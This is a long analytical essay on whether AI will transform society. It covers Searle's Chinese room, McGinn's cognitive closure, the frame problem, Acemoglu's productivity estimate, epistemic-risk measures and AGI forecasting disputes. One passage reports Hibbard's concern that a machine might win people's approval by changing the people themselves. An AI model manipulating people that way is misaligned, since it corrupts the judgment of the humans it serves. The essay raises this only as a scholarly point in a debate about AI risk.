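Fisher and Severini describe Searle and the philosopher Colin McGinn as holding that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution, so non-biological intelligence is probably impossible. Searle explicitly rejected this view. In the 1990 article he wrote that he had "not tried to show that only biologically based systems like our brains can think", and called the question "up for grabs". In the 1980 paper he wrote that a man-made machine obviously could think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain. He thought other chemistry might also work, and that Martians might have minds made of different stuff.

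Searle repeated the point in 1999, when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He had no objection in principle to artificial hardware that causes consciousness, but he thought success very unlikely until scientists knew how the brain does it. Fisher and Severini are therefore right that Searle considered the mind too poorly understood for anyone to expect to build one soon. His doubt, however, was about the state of neuroscience, and new discoveries could remove it.

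McGinn is an even less suitable example of a denier. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argued that people may never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form a concept of that property. A monkey, for example, presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, though electrons are real.

McGinn holds that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, accounts for consciousness, but that human minds are closed to it. In his view, people cannot find P by looking inward, which reveals conscious experience but not how it depends on the brain, or by studying the brain, which reveals neural activity but not why any experience comes with it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) objects that people could still discover and state an explanation that nobody finds intuitive.

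Even if McGinn is right, people might build a conscious machine without understanding what made it conscious, much as evolution produced conscious animals without any understanding being involved. Harnad (2003), in *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, thinks that a robot whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a person's could probably feel, but that nobody would ever be able to explain how or why.

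McGinn criticised the forecasters of his day in a review of three books, by Kurzweil, Moravec and Neil Gershenfeld. According to Tech Monitor, he objected that they assumed people could build a conscious machine despite deep ignorance of how brains produce consciousness. In his letter replying to the review, Moravec complained that McGinn had called the Chinese room a "devastating" argument against machine understanding. Both of McGinn's objections are reasons to doubt forecasts of conscious machines by a certain date. His idea of cognitive closure bears more directly on the other half of Fisher and Severini's question, whether people could tell if they had succeeded.

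### Whether a machine must understand to transform society

Even if Searle was right that no program can produce understanding, a skeptic about transformation would also have to show that machines need understanding to change society. Searle didn't believe they do. In his review of Kurzweil, he assumed for the sake of argument that computers would be able to do everything Kurzweil predicted, and he called such successes irrelevant to the questions about consciousness that interested him.

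Searle discussed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, scored them and chose the move that led to the best score. Searle said that only Kasparov was literally playing chess, because the computer did not know what its symbols stood for. Kasparov still lost, and if a machine of this kind could design medicines or run a factory better than people can, its results would affect the economy whether or not it understood what it was doing.

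The Chinese room itself illustrates this. Searle stipulates that nobody outside the room can tell its replies from a native speaker's. A company that needed Chinese letters answered could therefore use the room, if it was fast and cheap enough. Searle said that "simulated cognition" would have been a better name for artificial intelligence, and his argument doesn't limit how good the simulation can become.

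Understanding does matter to some parts of the transformationalist forecast. Kurzweil expects people to escape death by copying their minds onto better hardware. Searle compared this to expecting a perfect computer simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza. If he was right, a copied mind might say it was well without experiencing anything. This would defeat Kurzweil's vision of immortality, although it might not affect economic output.

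Searle applied the same idea to the dangers of AI in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that he told readers not to fear superintelligent computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us", since computers have no real motives. He thought that for many purposes it did not matter whether a machine was conscious, but that malice had to be real to be worth worrying about.

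The computer scientist Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, thought Searle was wrong about this because the danger lies in what a machine does. Self-driving cars can kill people without wanting to, and computers that ran the entire world economy could do far more harm. Hibbard also feared that a machine might seek people's approval by changing the people themselves. Hibbard's argument is better than Searle's, because a virus also has no motives and is still harmful.

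Some transformationalists' arguments do depend on consciousness. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion defined uncontrollable AI by mental states such as consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling, and tended to assume that machines would reach these states. Searle's argument seriously challenges these papers, but it does not affect others in the review that defined AI by what it can do.

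### Arguments that machines cannot perform

To rule out transformation, a denier needs an argument about what machines can do. One candidate is the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted machines to reason logically from written statements about the world. If a robot moves a cup, it has to know that the cup has moved, and also that the walls are the same colour and the door is still shut. Programmers cannot write down everything that each action leaves unchanged.

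Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless something changes them. But philosophers saw a broader problem in how any thinker picks out the few facts that matter from countless others. Fisher and Severini use the term in this broader sense and cite a 1984 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that explains it with three imaginary robots.

The first robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, knowing that the bomb is also on the wagon but failing to see that this matters. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. This robot has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, stays outside the room because it is occupied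 with ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones.

Unlike the Chinese room, this is an argument about what machines can do, so their performance counts as evidence. Language models learn from enormous numbers of examples which parts of a text matter for what comes next, rather than reasoning from a list of hand-written facts. By Clark's figures, leading systems in early 2026 could complete tasks that would take a person about twelve hours. A system as helpless as Dennett's robots could not do that. But the tasks are mostly in software, where the relevant facts are largely in the files. The problem may still be serious in jobs such as nursing or diplomacy, where people must notice things that nobody has written down. Fisher and Severini conclude only that machines may still have thresholds to cross, which is a much weaker claim than that they will never cross them.

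More recently, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues tried to prove a limit mathematically in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented. The engineer must find a program of limited size that behaves as people do in a given range of situations. The program can make many mistakes, as long as it does noticeably better than guessing.

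Van Rooij and colleagues show that no practical method can guarantee success at this task if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true. The task is at least as hard as a class of problems for which every known method takes impossibly long on large instances. They conclude that machine learning will not soon produce human-like AI, and that systems which seem close to it are at best "decoys".

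In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof in effect allows the link between situations and behaviour to be almost anything, including patterns designed to be hard to learn. Human behaviour could be much more regular. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and consider which patterns a particular learning system can easily learn.

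The history of the field supports Guerzhoy. Computer scientists proved decades ago that training even a neural network with three nodes can be intractable in the worst case, but engineers now routinely train networks with billions of connections because the problems they care about are not the worst cases. The theorem also concerns imitating human behaviour, whereas a machine could transform the economy by doing useful work in ways no person would. Van Rooij and colleagues have a good reply to anyone who thinks more data and computing power must eventually produce a human-like mind, but they have not shown that AGI is impossible.

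### Why abstainers avoid the long-range forecast

Abstainers do not need to prove any limit on machines. Fisher and Severini take Margaret Boden as their main example. The last chapter of her short introduction to AI (2018) is about the singularity, and most of it discusses obstacles that she thought believers had misunderstood. She called herself a skeptic of both the singularity and the long-term thinking that leads people to expect it.

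According to Fisher and Severini, some skeptics like her put shorter-range questions first because current AI development faces serious obstacles. This view is partly a forecast, since obstacles are a reason to put off thinking about AGI only if they will take a long time to overcome. Someone who holds this view is closer to the weak skeptics than to a person who has no idea what will happen.

Bareis and colleagues make a stronger case for abstaining. They found that papers on existential risk very often calculate dates, probabilities and thresholds for events that have never happened. One paper they reviewed gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 a high enough probability to argue that it will happen. Another estimated that systems built on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think that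 people who publish such numbers gain the authority of science and the standing of experts, although nobody can check the numbers.

They also found that almost none of the 81 papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Calculations that leave out what might slow development do not deserve much trust, so there is good reason to reject many of the published numbers. The omission is a weaker reason to reject forecasting itself, because a forecaster can include chips and investment, as several of the economists discussed earlier do.

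Bareis and colleagues would prefer to judge futures by how plausible they are, but calling one future more plausible than another is already a rough estimate of probability, even without a number. Bareis and colleagues also approve of a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence will grow rapidly, because hardware progress is slowing and research is becoming less productive. This is also a forecast, and it relies on trends that could change.

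### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu abstains from forecasting the distant future but is very precise about the near future. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024, he estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He relied on Hulten's theorem, the rule that when a task becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the task's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage saving. If a task that makes up 2 per cent of the economy becomes 10 per cent cheaper, for example, productivity rises by 0.2 per cent.

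Acemoglu built up the two numbers from other people's studies:

- **The share of tasks affected.** About 20 per cent of tasks, by value, are ones that AI could do or help with. A study of computer vision suggested that it would pay to use AI for only 23 per cent of such tasks within ten years. Multiplied together, these give 4.6 per cent of the economy.
- **The cost savings.** Experiments with workers who used AI suggested average savings of about 27 per cent in labour costs. Labour is only a little more than half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4 per cent.

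Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives about 0.66 per cent, Acemoglu's upper estimate for the whole decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. He then lowered it to about 0.53 per cent because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In hard tasks, such as deciding how to treat an unusual patient, success depends on the context and is difficult to measure. He kept the upper estimate of 0.66 per cent when *Economic Policy* published the paper in January 2025.

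Since the method is simple multiplication, anyone can try other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Tasks AI could affect | Share worth doing with AI | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| AI pays for itself in every task it could affect | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| More capable and cheaper AI | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6.0% |

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with different readings of the evidence. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Their lowest estimate is about the same as Acemoglu's, and their median is about ten times as high. The share of tasks that AI can do profitably is especially uncertain. Acemoglu based his estimate of it on computer vision, which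 often needs cameras and custom-built systems, while a language model can serve many offices with little extra equipment.

Critics also object that his total leaves out new kinds of work that AI might create and any effect on the pace of research. According to Fisher and Severini, he was skeptical of long-term forecasts about research productivity in particular, and deliberately limited his estimate to ten years. This is a reasonable way to make an estimate from existing evidence. But transformationalists expect AI to transform the economy by speeding up research, so an estimate that excludes this effect cannot count as evidence against them.

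Hulten's theorem is also accurate only for small changes. Suppose AI made every task in the economy 90 per cent cheaper. Simple multiplication gives a gain of 90 per cent, but the same resources would then produce ten times as much, a gain of 900 per cent. Acemoglu's method works well only if AI is a modest improvement rather than AGI, which he assumed without testing.

He gives a reason for this assumption in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote. Where there is no good information about the desired outcome, he argues, AI must learn from how people act, and so "will not lead to better than human performance". This may be true of many hard tasks, but it limits AI less where a computer can check the result, as it often can in mathematics and programming. AI could also have a very large effect without being better than people, if it can do the same work faster and more cheaply.

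Fisher and Severini classify Acemoglu as a strong skeptic and say that his conclusions about AI's impact fell far below those of even the weak skeptics. This comparison is hard to interpret because Modis, their main weak skeptic, forecasts milestones into the 2160s, while Acemoglu's estimate ends in the mid-2030s. Someone could accept his 0.66 per cent and still expect AGI in 2050. Acemoglu gives a low estimate for the next ten years and abstains only on the period after that. But the titles of two articles he also published in 2024, *Don't Believe the AI Hype* and *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, express more confidence about the long run than his choice of time frame would justify.

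### How much history to use

Forecasters who do look beyond ten years must decide how much of the past to learn from. Fisher and Severini observe that work on very long trends has no agreed methods or vocabulary, so disputes such as the one between Kurzweil and Modis tend to go unresolved. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities, which have shown little interest in history on this scale and so left the subject to people outside the humanities and social sciences.

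As evidence of academic bias against long-term perspectives, Fisher and Severini quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that "the vast majority of academic and industry AI researchers" were deeply skeptical of the optimism in Kurzweil's book. But Goertzel's remark covers researchers in companies as well as universities, and it describes only their opinion of Kurzweil's outlook. People can be skeptical of a book because they have considered its argument and found it weak. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Fisher and Severini's own claim that singularitarian thinking was pervasive among AI researchers when Bostrom relied on surveys of them in 2014, since opinion would have had to change a great deal in seven years.

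A long record is useful because changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions are so rare that a short record contains none. A careful observer in 1700 who looked only at the previous hundred years would have expected slow growth to continue and missed the largest economic change since farming. Someone who studies only the decades since 1950 has the same problem.

But two revolutions are very few cases to learn from, and the forecast depends on how the forecaster measures time. Two in about 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which gives a chance of less than 0.2 per cent in any decade. A forecaster could instead measure time in doublings of world output. By Hanson's estimates, output doubled about thirteen times in the farming era. At the industrial era's much faster rate, thirteen doublings take only about 82 years, so by this measure the next revolution is already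 overdue. The historical record does not show which calculation is right.

Going further back in history adds cases, but they are less relevant. Kurzweil's trend includes the origin of life, whose causes do not apply to computer chips. A forecaster has grounds to extend a trend when its causes are still at work. This favours using periods when people, institutions and incentives resembled today's, and counts heavily against using cosmic history. A few centuries of economic growth can show that great changes in its pace are possible, but a forecaster needs evidence about AI itself to say whether one will come in the 2030s or the 2130s.

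### Whether a government can refuse to forecast

A scholar can decline to forecast AGI, but a government usually has to decide whether to prepare for it, even if it decides to do nothing. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage if AGI arrived within twenty years. Leaving aside other benefits, the measure is worth its cost if the chance of AGI by then is above 2 per cent. A minister who rejects it because nobody can predict AGI is acting as if the chance were lower. The minister need not know whether the chance is 10 or 60 per cent, but must judge whether it is above 2 per cent.

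Bareis and colleagues argue that focusing on extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI already does, such as its use in policing vulnerable groups. They are right that attention is limited, but deciding how much each problem deserves requires comparing how likely and how serious the problems are.

Governments can avoid relying on some forecasts by choosing measures that would help in any case. If companies had to report serious accidents with AI, for example, the reports would be useful whether AI turned out to be like electricity or like nothing before it.

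Another option is to wait for better evidence, which is sensible if the warning will come early enough. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a paper that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, suggests that clear signs of AGI may appear no more than two years before it arrives. The European Union took more than three years to turn its first proposal for an AI Act into law. If Yudkowsky is right, a government that waits for clear signs will be too late to pass a law of that kind. An abstainer may well doubt him, but deciding to wait still requires some estimate of how much warning there will be.

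## Epistemic risk and the four positions

Fisher and Severini distinguish strong and weak variants of transformationalism and skepticism by how much epistemic risk people tolerate, but they never define the term. Philosophers have developed several definitions. On the simplest, a strong transformationalist and a denier of machine intelligence run the same risk. An abstainer, whom Fisher and Severini also call a strong skeptic, runs the least.

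### Believing truths and avoiding errors

The idea goes back to the philosopher William James, who wrote in 1896, "We must know the truth; and we must avoid error". Boris Babic (2025), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, treats this passage as the starting point of every theory of epistemic risk, because the two aims compete. A person who refuses to believe anything makes no mistakes but learns nothing, while one who believes readily learns more but is wrong more often.

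People weigh the two aims differently. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, Babic contrasts Thomas Jefferson, who thought ignorance better than error, with James, who recommended "a certain lightness of heart" about being wrong. Abstainers who will not forecast AGI side with Jefferson, while Kurzweil, who names a decade for the singularity, is closer to James.

The same trade-off arises for credences, which can be more or less accurate. A credence of 99 per cent in a claim is very accurate if the claim is true and very inaccurate if it is false, while a credence of 50 per cent is moderately inaccurate either way.

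### Babic's measure

To measure epistemic risk, Babic starts with a penalty for inaccuracy. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's credence in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For someone with credence *p* that AI will transform society, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it does and *p*² if it does not.

At a credence of 0.5 both penalties are 0.25. Babic calls this the risk-free credence and compares it to insurance, since a person who holds it knows in advance how inaccurate they will turn out to be. Further from the middle, one penalty shrinks and the other grows. Babic defines epistemic risk as the area between the two penalty curves, from the risk-free credence to the credence a person actually holds:

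*R*(*p*) = ∫ |*t*² − (1 − *t*)²| d*t* = ∫ |2*t* − 1| d*t* = (*p* − 0.5)²

Both integrals run between 0.5 and *p*. The risk is 0 at a credence of 0.5 and rises to 0.25 at complete certainty in either direction. Later in the paper, Babic's formula for the Brier score is higher by a constant 0.25, which does not affect any comparison.

Fisher and Severini attach no numbers to their positions, so the credences in this table are only examples.

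| Position | Credence in transformation | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Epistemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.2401 |
| Weak transformationalist | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Abstainer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weak skeptic | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Denier | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.2401 |

The strong transformationalist and the denier take equal epistemic risks in predicting opposite outcomes. A "strong" transformationalist is therefore bold, but a "strong" skeptic can be either bold, like the denier, or as cautious as possible, like the abstainer. If Fisher and Severini want the variants to reflect tolerance for epistemic risk, they should put deniers and abstainers at opposite ends of the skeptical camp, with weak skeptics between them.

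People who take a high epistemic risk may not feel that they are doing so. A person at 0.99 sees a 1% chance of the large penalty, so by their own estimate the average penalty is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801, or 0.0099. The abstainer expects 0.25. Babic proves that epistemic risk and this expected penalty always add up to the same total, here 0.25, so the people in the debate who take the most risk also expect to be the most accurate.

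### Limits of the measure

A high score on this measure is not a fault in itself. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a lottery ticket will lose also runs a risk of 0.2401, and is reasonable to be that sure. Babic deliberately leaves evidence out of the measure, which compares only how much accuracy people stand to gain or lose. To criticise Kurzweil's confidence, a skeptic has to show that the evidence does not support it, and a denier's confidence must be judged against the evidence too.

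Duncan Pritchard, whose work Babic discusses, calls a belief risky if it could easily have been false, however probable it was. The belief that a lottery ticket will lose is risky in this sense, because a slightly different draw would have made the ticket a winner. Unlike Babic's definition, Pritchard's accounts for luck. Suppose AI does transform society in the 2040s, but for reasons unrelated to a law of accelerating returns. Someone who had believed in the transformation only because of that law would have been right by luck.

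Babic's result also depends on treating the two kinds of error alike. One alternative penalizes a credence *p* by (1 − *p*)³ if the claim is true and by *p*²(3 − 2*p*)/2 if it is false. The safest credence is then about 0.42. The strong transformationalist and the denier still have nearly equal risks, at 0.187 and 0.183.

A more serious problem for the abstainer is how to divide up the possibilities. If there are three possible outcomes and the penalty treats them alike, the risk-free choice is to give each a third. When the outcomes are transformation by 2050, transformation later and no transformation, someone who takes no risk therefore gives transformation a two-thirds chance of happening eventually, which is the credence of a weak transformationalist. A person with no idea cannot avoid this by answering "50 per cent" to every question, because someone who gives even odds for transformation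 by 2050 and even odds for transformation by 2100 is certain that it will not happen between those dates. Abstainers do better to say that they have no credence at all, although Babic's measure then does not apply to them.

The measure describes a credence, while Fisher and Severini write about tolerance, which is a trait of a person. Babic warns against inferring one from the other. Someone with a credence of 0.75 might avoid risk but care more about one kind of error, or might treat the errors alike and be happy to take risks. The evidence might also have led them to that credence. Kurzweil's confidence alone doesn't show whether he is willing to take risks or is cautious but considers the evidence overwhelming.

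### Pettigrew's account

Richard Pettigrew, in the 2022 book that Babic reviews, makes tolerance for risk part of how people arrive at their beliefs. He accepts that, under penalties such as the Brier score, risk tolerance gives people no reason to change a credence they already hold. Someone with a credence of 0.7 will calculate that any other credence has a higher expected penalty. But this calculation requires an existing credence, so Pettigrew applies attitudes to risk at the beginning, when a person has no evidence and has to choose a starting credence.

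His rule ranks the possible outcomes of each credence from best to worst and takes a weighted average. With only two outcomes the calculation is short. Let λ be the weight a person gives to the best case, leaving 1 − λ for the worst. For a credence above 0.5, the best case is that the claim is true, and the weighted penalty is:

λ(1 − *p*)² + (1 − λ)*p*²

This is lowest when *p* equals λ. Because the Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, a credence of 1 − λ does just as well. A person who gives the best case a weight of 0.99 may start at 0.99 or 0.01, and one who gives it 0.7 may start at 0.7 or 0.3. Anyone who gives the best case a weight of 0.5 or less should start at 0.5.

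A person's attitude to risk thus determines how far from the middle they start, but not on which side. It could explain why some transformationalists are more confident than others, but something else must explain why a confident person becomes a transformationalist instead of a denier.

Pettigrew's account offers an explanation of why disagreements last. Suppose two people start with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 that a transformation is coming, then learn something that is three times as likely if it is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, multiplies each person's odds by three. The first person's odds go from 4:1 to 12:1, a credence of about 0.92. The second person's go from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of about 0.43. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, yet one now thinks transformation very likely and the other still thinks it somewhat unlikely.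 In their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Different starting credences would produce this pattern, but so would different readings of the data.

Babic objects that Pettigrew's account seems to assume that people can choose what to believe. If they cannot, no one can follow a rule for choosing starting credences. He prefers to use epistemic risk only to evaluate beliefs, for example to say that Alice's credences are riskier than Gigi's. The objection has some force, since people presumably do not become transformationalists by choosing a value for λ. But people have some indirect control over their beliefs. They decide what to read, whom to trust, and whether to give any weight to a long theoretical argument, and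 someone who hates being wrong may decide differently from someone who hates missing out on a truth.

The larger difficulty for the debate over AI is that, on Pettigrew's account, every starting credence is rational under some attitude to risk. Babic raises the case of someone who starts out highly confident in a wild conspiracy theory, and wishes Pettigrew had said more about what is wrong with the belief itself. Critics who think Kurzweil's confidence or Searle's supposed denial of machine intelligence is unreasonable would get no help from this account unless they could show that the believer had mishandled the evidence.

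### Acting on a low credence

Epistemic risk concerns the accuracy of beliefs, while inductive risk concerns the practical harm that follows when people accept a false claim or reject a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require much better evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to decisions made earlier in research, such as how to classify a borderline tissue sample in a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats.

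The earlier example of a £1 billion safety measure follows a general rule. Let *p* be a person's credence that a transformation will come, *F* the loss from preparing for one that never comes, and *M* the loss from failing to prepare for one that does. Preparing is the better choice if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is nineteen times *F*, this threshold is 0.05, so a weak skeptic with a credence of 0.2 should support the same preparations as Kurzweil.

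The same reasoning can also lead a weak transformationalist to act like a skeptic. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will make everyone rich within twenty years might consider giving up saving for retirement. If they stop saving and are wrong, they will be poor in old age. If they keep saving and the riches arrive, they will only have gone without some holidays. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, they need to be more than 90 per cent sure before they stop, so at 70 per cent they should keep saving.

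People's actions are therefore poor evidence of which camp they belong to. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and still decide differently, since one may worry more about security and the other about lost innovation. They recommend that governments make detailed plans for AGI even if it is unlikely, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. A minister who followed this advice would act like a transformationalist without necessarily expecting AGI to transform society.

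Babic does not fully separate the two kinds of risk. His example is a weather forecaster who cares more about missing a tornado than about predicting one that does not come. He thinks this is a perfectly good reason to penalize the two errors differently when measuring the forecaster's accuracy. But the forecaster could instead be scored in the ordinary way, give a 10 per cent chance, and still recommend that people take shelter. The second approach is better for public forecasts about AI, because the same error can harm some users more than others. A school, an insurer and an army can all use the same 10 per cent estimate, but a number adjusted for the forecaster's own fears is hard for anyone else to use.

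### The burden of proof

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument. They hold that anyone who wants to justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon must argue that non-biological intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. They grant that the weak transformationalist's case is difficult but not impossible to make.

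They are right that a forecast with many necessary conditions is less probable than any one of them, but some of their conditions are not necessary. A machine could transform the economy even if no one could establish that it was intelligent. Progress could be steady instead of exponential and still reach human ability, only later. A forecaster who relies on current spending on chips and research must assume that the next few decades will resemble the last few, which is a much weaker assumption than that history as a whole will stay on course. A weak transformationalist still has to defend something close to Bostrom's two conditions, that superintelligence is feasible and that development will last long enough to reach it.

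Weak skeptics and deniers make forecasts, and they need arguments for them just as Kurzweil does for his. Skeptics who are merely unpersuaded don't have this burden, because they have claimed nothing about the future.

Courts set different burdens of proof for different decisions, which is another example of inductive risk. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80 per cent likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go. The same juror could find against the defendant in a civil case over money. Likewise, transformationalists should meet a much higher standard of proof when they ask a government to shut down an industry than when they ask it to write a contingency plan.

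Another argument against transformationalists is that their claim starts with a probability too low for ordinary evidence to make it credible. Our species has lived through about 3,000 centuries. If each was equally likely to contain the most important change in human history, the chance that it falls in this one is about 0.03 per cent. To raise that to 20 per cent, a person would need evidence that is about 750 times as likely to appear if the change is coming this century as if it is not.

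Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the economic definition of transformative AI, replied to this line of thought in 2021 by arguing that people already live in a very strange time, so the present century is not a random draw from the 3,000. The world economy grows far faster than it did for almost all of history, and it cannot keep doing so for long on a historical scale. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would end up about 10<sup>86</sup> times as large, and the visible universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Growth must therefore change greatly in much less time than has passed since the invention of farming.

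Karnofsky's reply is a strong objection to the figure of 0.03 per cent. If his argument justified a starting point of 1 per cent, for example, evidence that multiplied the odds by about 25 would be enough to raise the probability to 20 per cent. But the argument supports a great change of some kind, which could be a slowdown like the one Modis expects, so it does not favour the transformationalists. It also gives little indication of timing, since 2 per cent growth could continue for several more centuries before it ran into limits of this sort.

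### Hard cases

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics of claims about today's AI, are difficult to place among the four positions. LeCun thinks that language models that generate text one piece at a time can never reach human-level intelligence, because they have no model of how the world works, no sensory experience, and no ability to plan. He has proposed a different design, which would learn abstract representations of the world from observation instead of predicting the next piece of text. But Sarma and colleagues also quote him saying in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

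Suppose someone with a view like LeCun's gives language models a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching AGI, and AI of some kind a 90 per cent chance of reaching it this century. This person is a denier about language models but a fairly confident transformationalist about AI in general, and takes a high epistemic risk in both cases, in opposite directions. Fisher and Severini's three questions cover non-biological intelligence, time frames and the pace of progress, but not which method will work, so they miss the subject on which LeCun disagrees most sharply with the companies that build language models.

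Marcus has doubts about current designs and serious doubts about how far deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading systems, can go. He is not a denier, because he does not claim that machine intelligence is impossible. He could count as either a late transformationalist or a weak skeptic, because the four positions include no deadline after which a prediction of transformation counts as failed.

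Economists who expect AGI soon but large economic effects much later pose a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that developed it; it then comes into use in products and workplaces; and finally it measurably affects things such as productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 can therefore both be right. The economist would seem to be a skeptic if asked about 2030 but a transformationalist if asked about 2060.

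### Three archetypes

Sarma and colleagues propose a different classification, based on what people think drives or limits progress. *Scaling maximalists* expect current designs to reach AGI with more computing power and help from AI in research. *Paradigm shift advocates* think deep learning is a sound foundation but that AGI needs new ideas, which may be modest improvements or a radical departure. *Economic skeptics* may accept early dates for AGI but expect regulation, the slow reorganisation of firms, and public opposition to delay its effects. The dates in this table come from Sarma and colleagues, and the last column shows where each group would fit among Fisher and Severini's positions.

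| Archetype | Expected date | Closest of the four positions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s | Strong or weak transformationalism, depending on confidence |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Weak transformationalism |
| Paradigm shift advocate, skeptical end | AGI in the 2050s or later | Weak transformationalism or weak skepticism, depending on the deadline |
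| Economic skeptic | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Weak skepticism for the next twenty years, possibly weak transformationalism after that |

LeCun and Marcus both fit the second archetype, with Marcus toward its skeptical end. People can also use the classification to decide what evidence to look for. For example, scaling maximalists gain support if larger models begin to handle problems unlike anything in their training data. Quick moves by firms to rebuild their work around AI would weaken the case for economic skepticism.

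The four positions are an attempt to capture how sure people are, which the archetypes leave out. Sarma and colleagues use Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as their example of a scaling maximalist. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". His date was among the earliest anyone gave, but the word "could" makes this a weak transformationalist claim. Altman called the future "unstoppable", which is a strong claim even without a date. A good classification would record separately how soon people expect a transformation and how certain they are of it.

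The archetypes have no place for deniers or abstainers either. Sarma and colleagues discuss a position similar to abstention separately, among objections to forecasting itself. Some researchers think "when will AGI arrive?" is a bad question because AI may remain excellent at some tasks and poor at others indefinitely, which would leave forecasters no single level of ability to predict. Someone who holds this view can still make forecasts about particular tasks, and would probably count as a strong skeptic in Fisher and Severini's scheme.

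Sarma and colleagues' classification is more useful for finding out which evidence would change a forecaster's mind, and Fisher and Severini's for judging whether a forecaster has claimed too much. Both papers describe the field as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

### What happened when the two sides talked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate the source of their dispute. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 of the 22 participants, nine generalist superforecasters and two domain experts, were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe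 by 2100. The other 11, all domain experts, were concerned about one. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended these concerned experts.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

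| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
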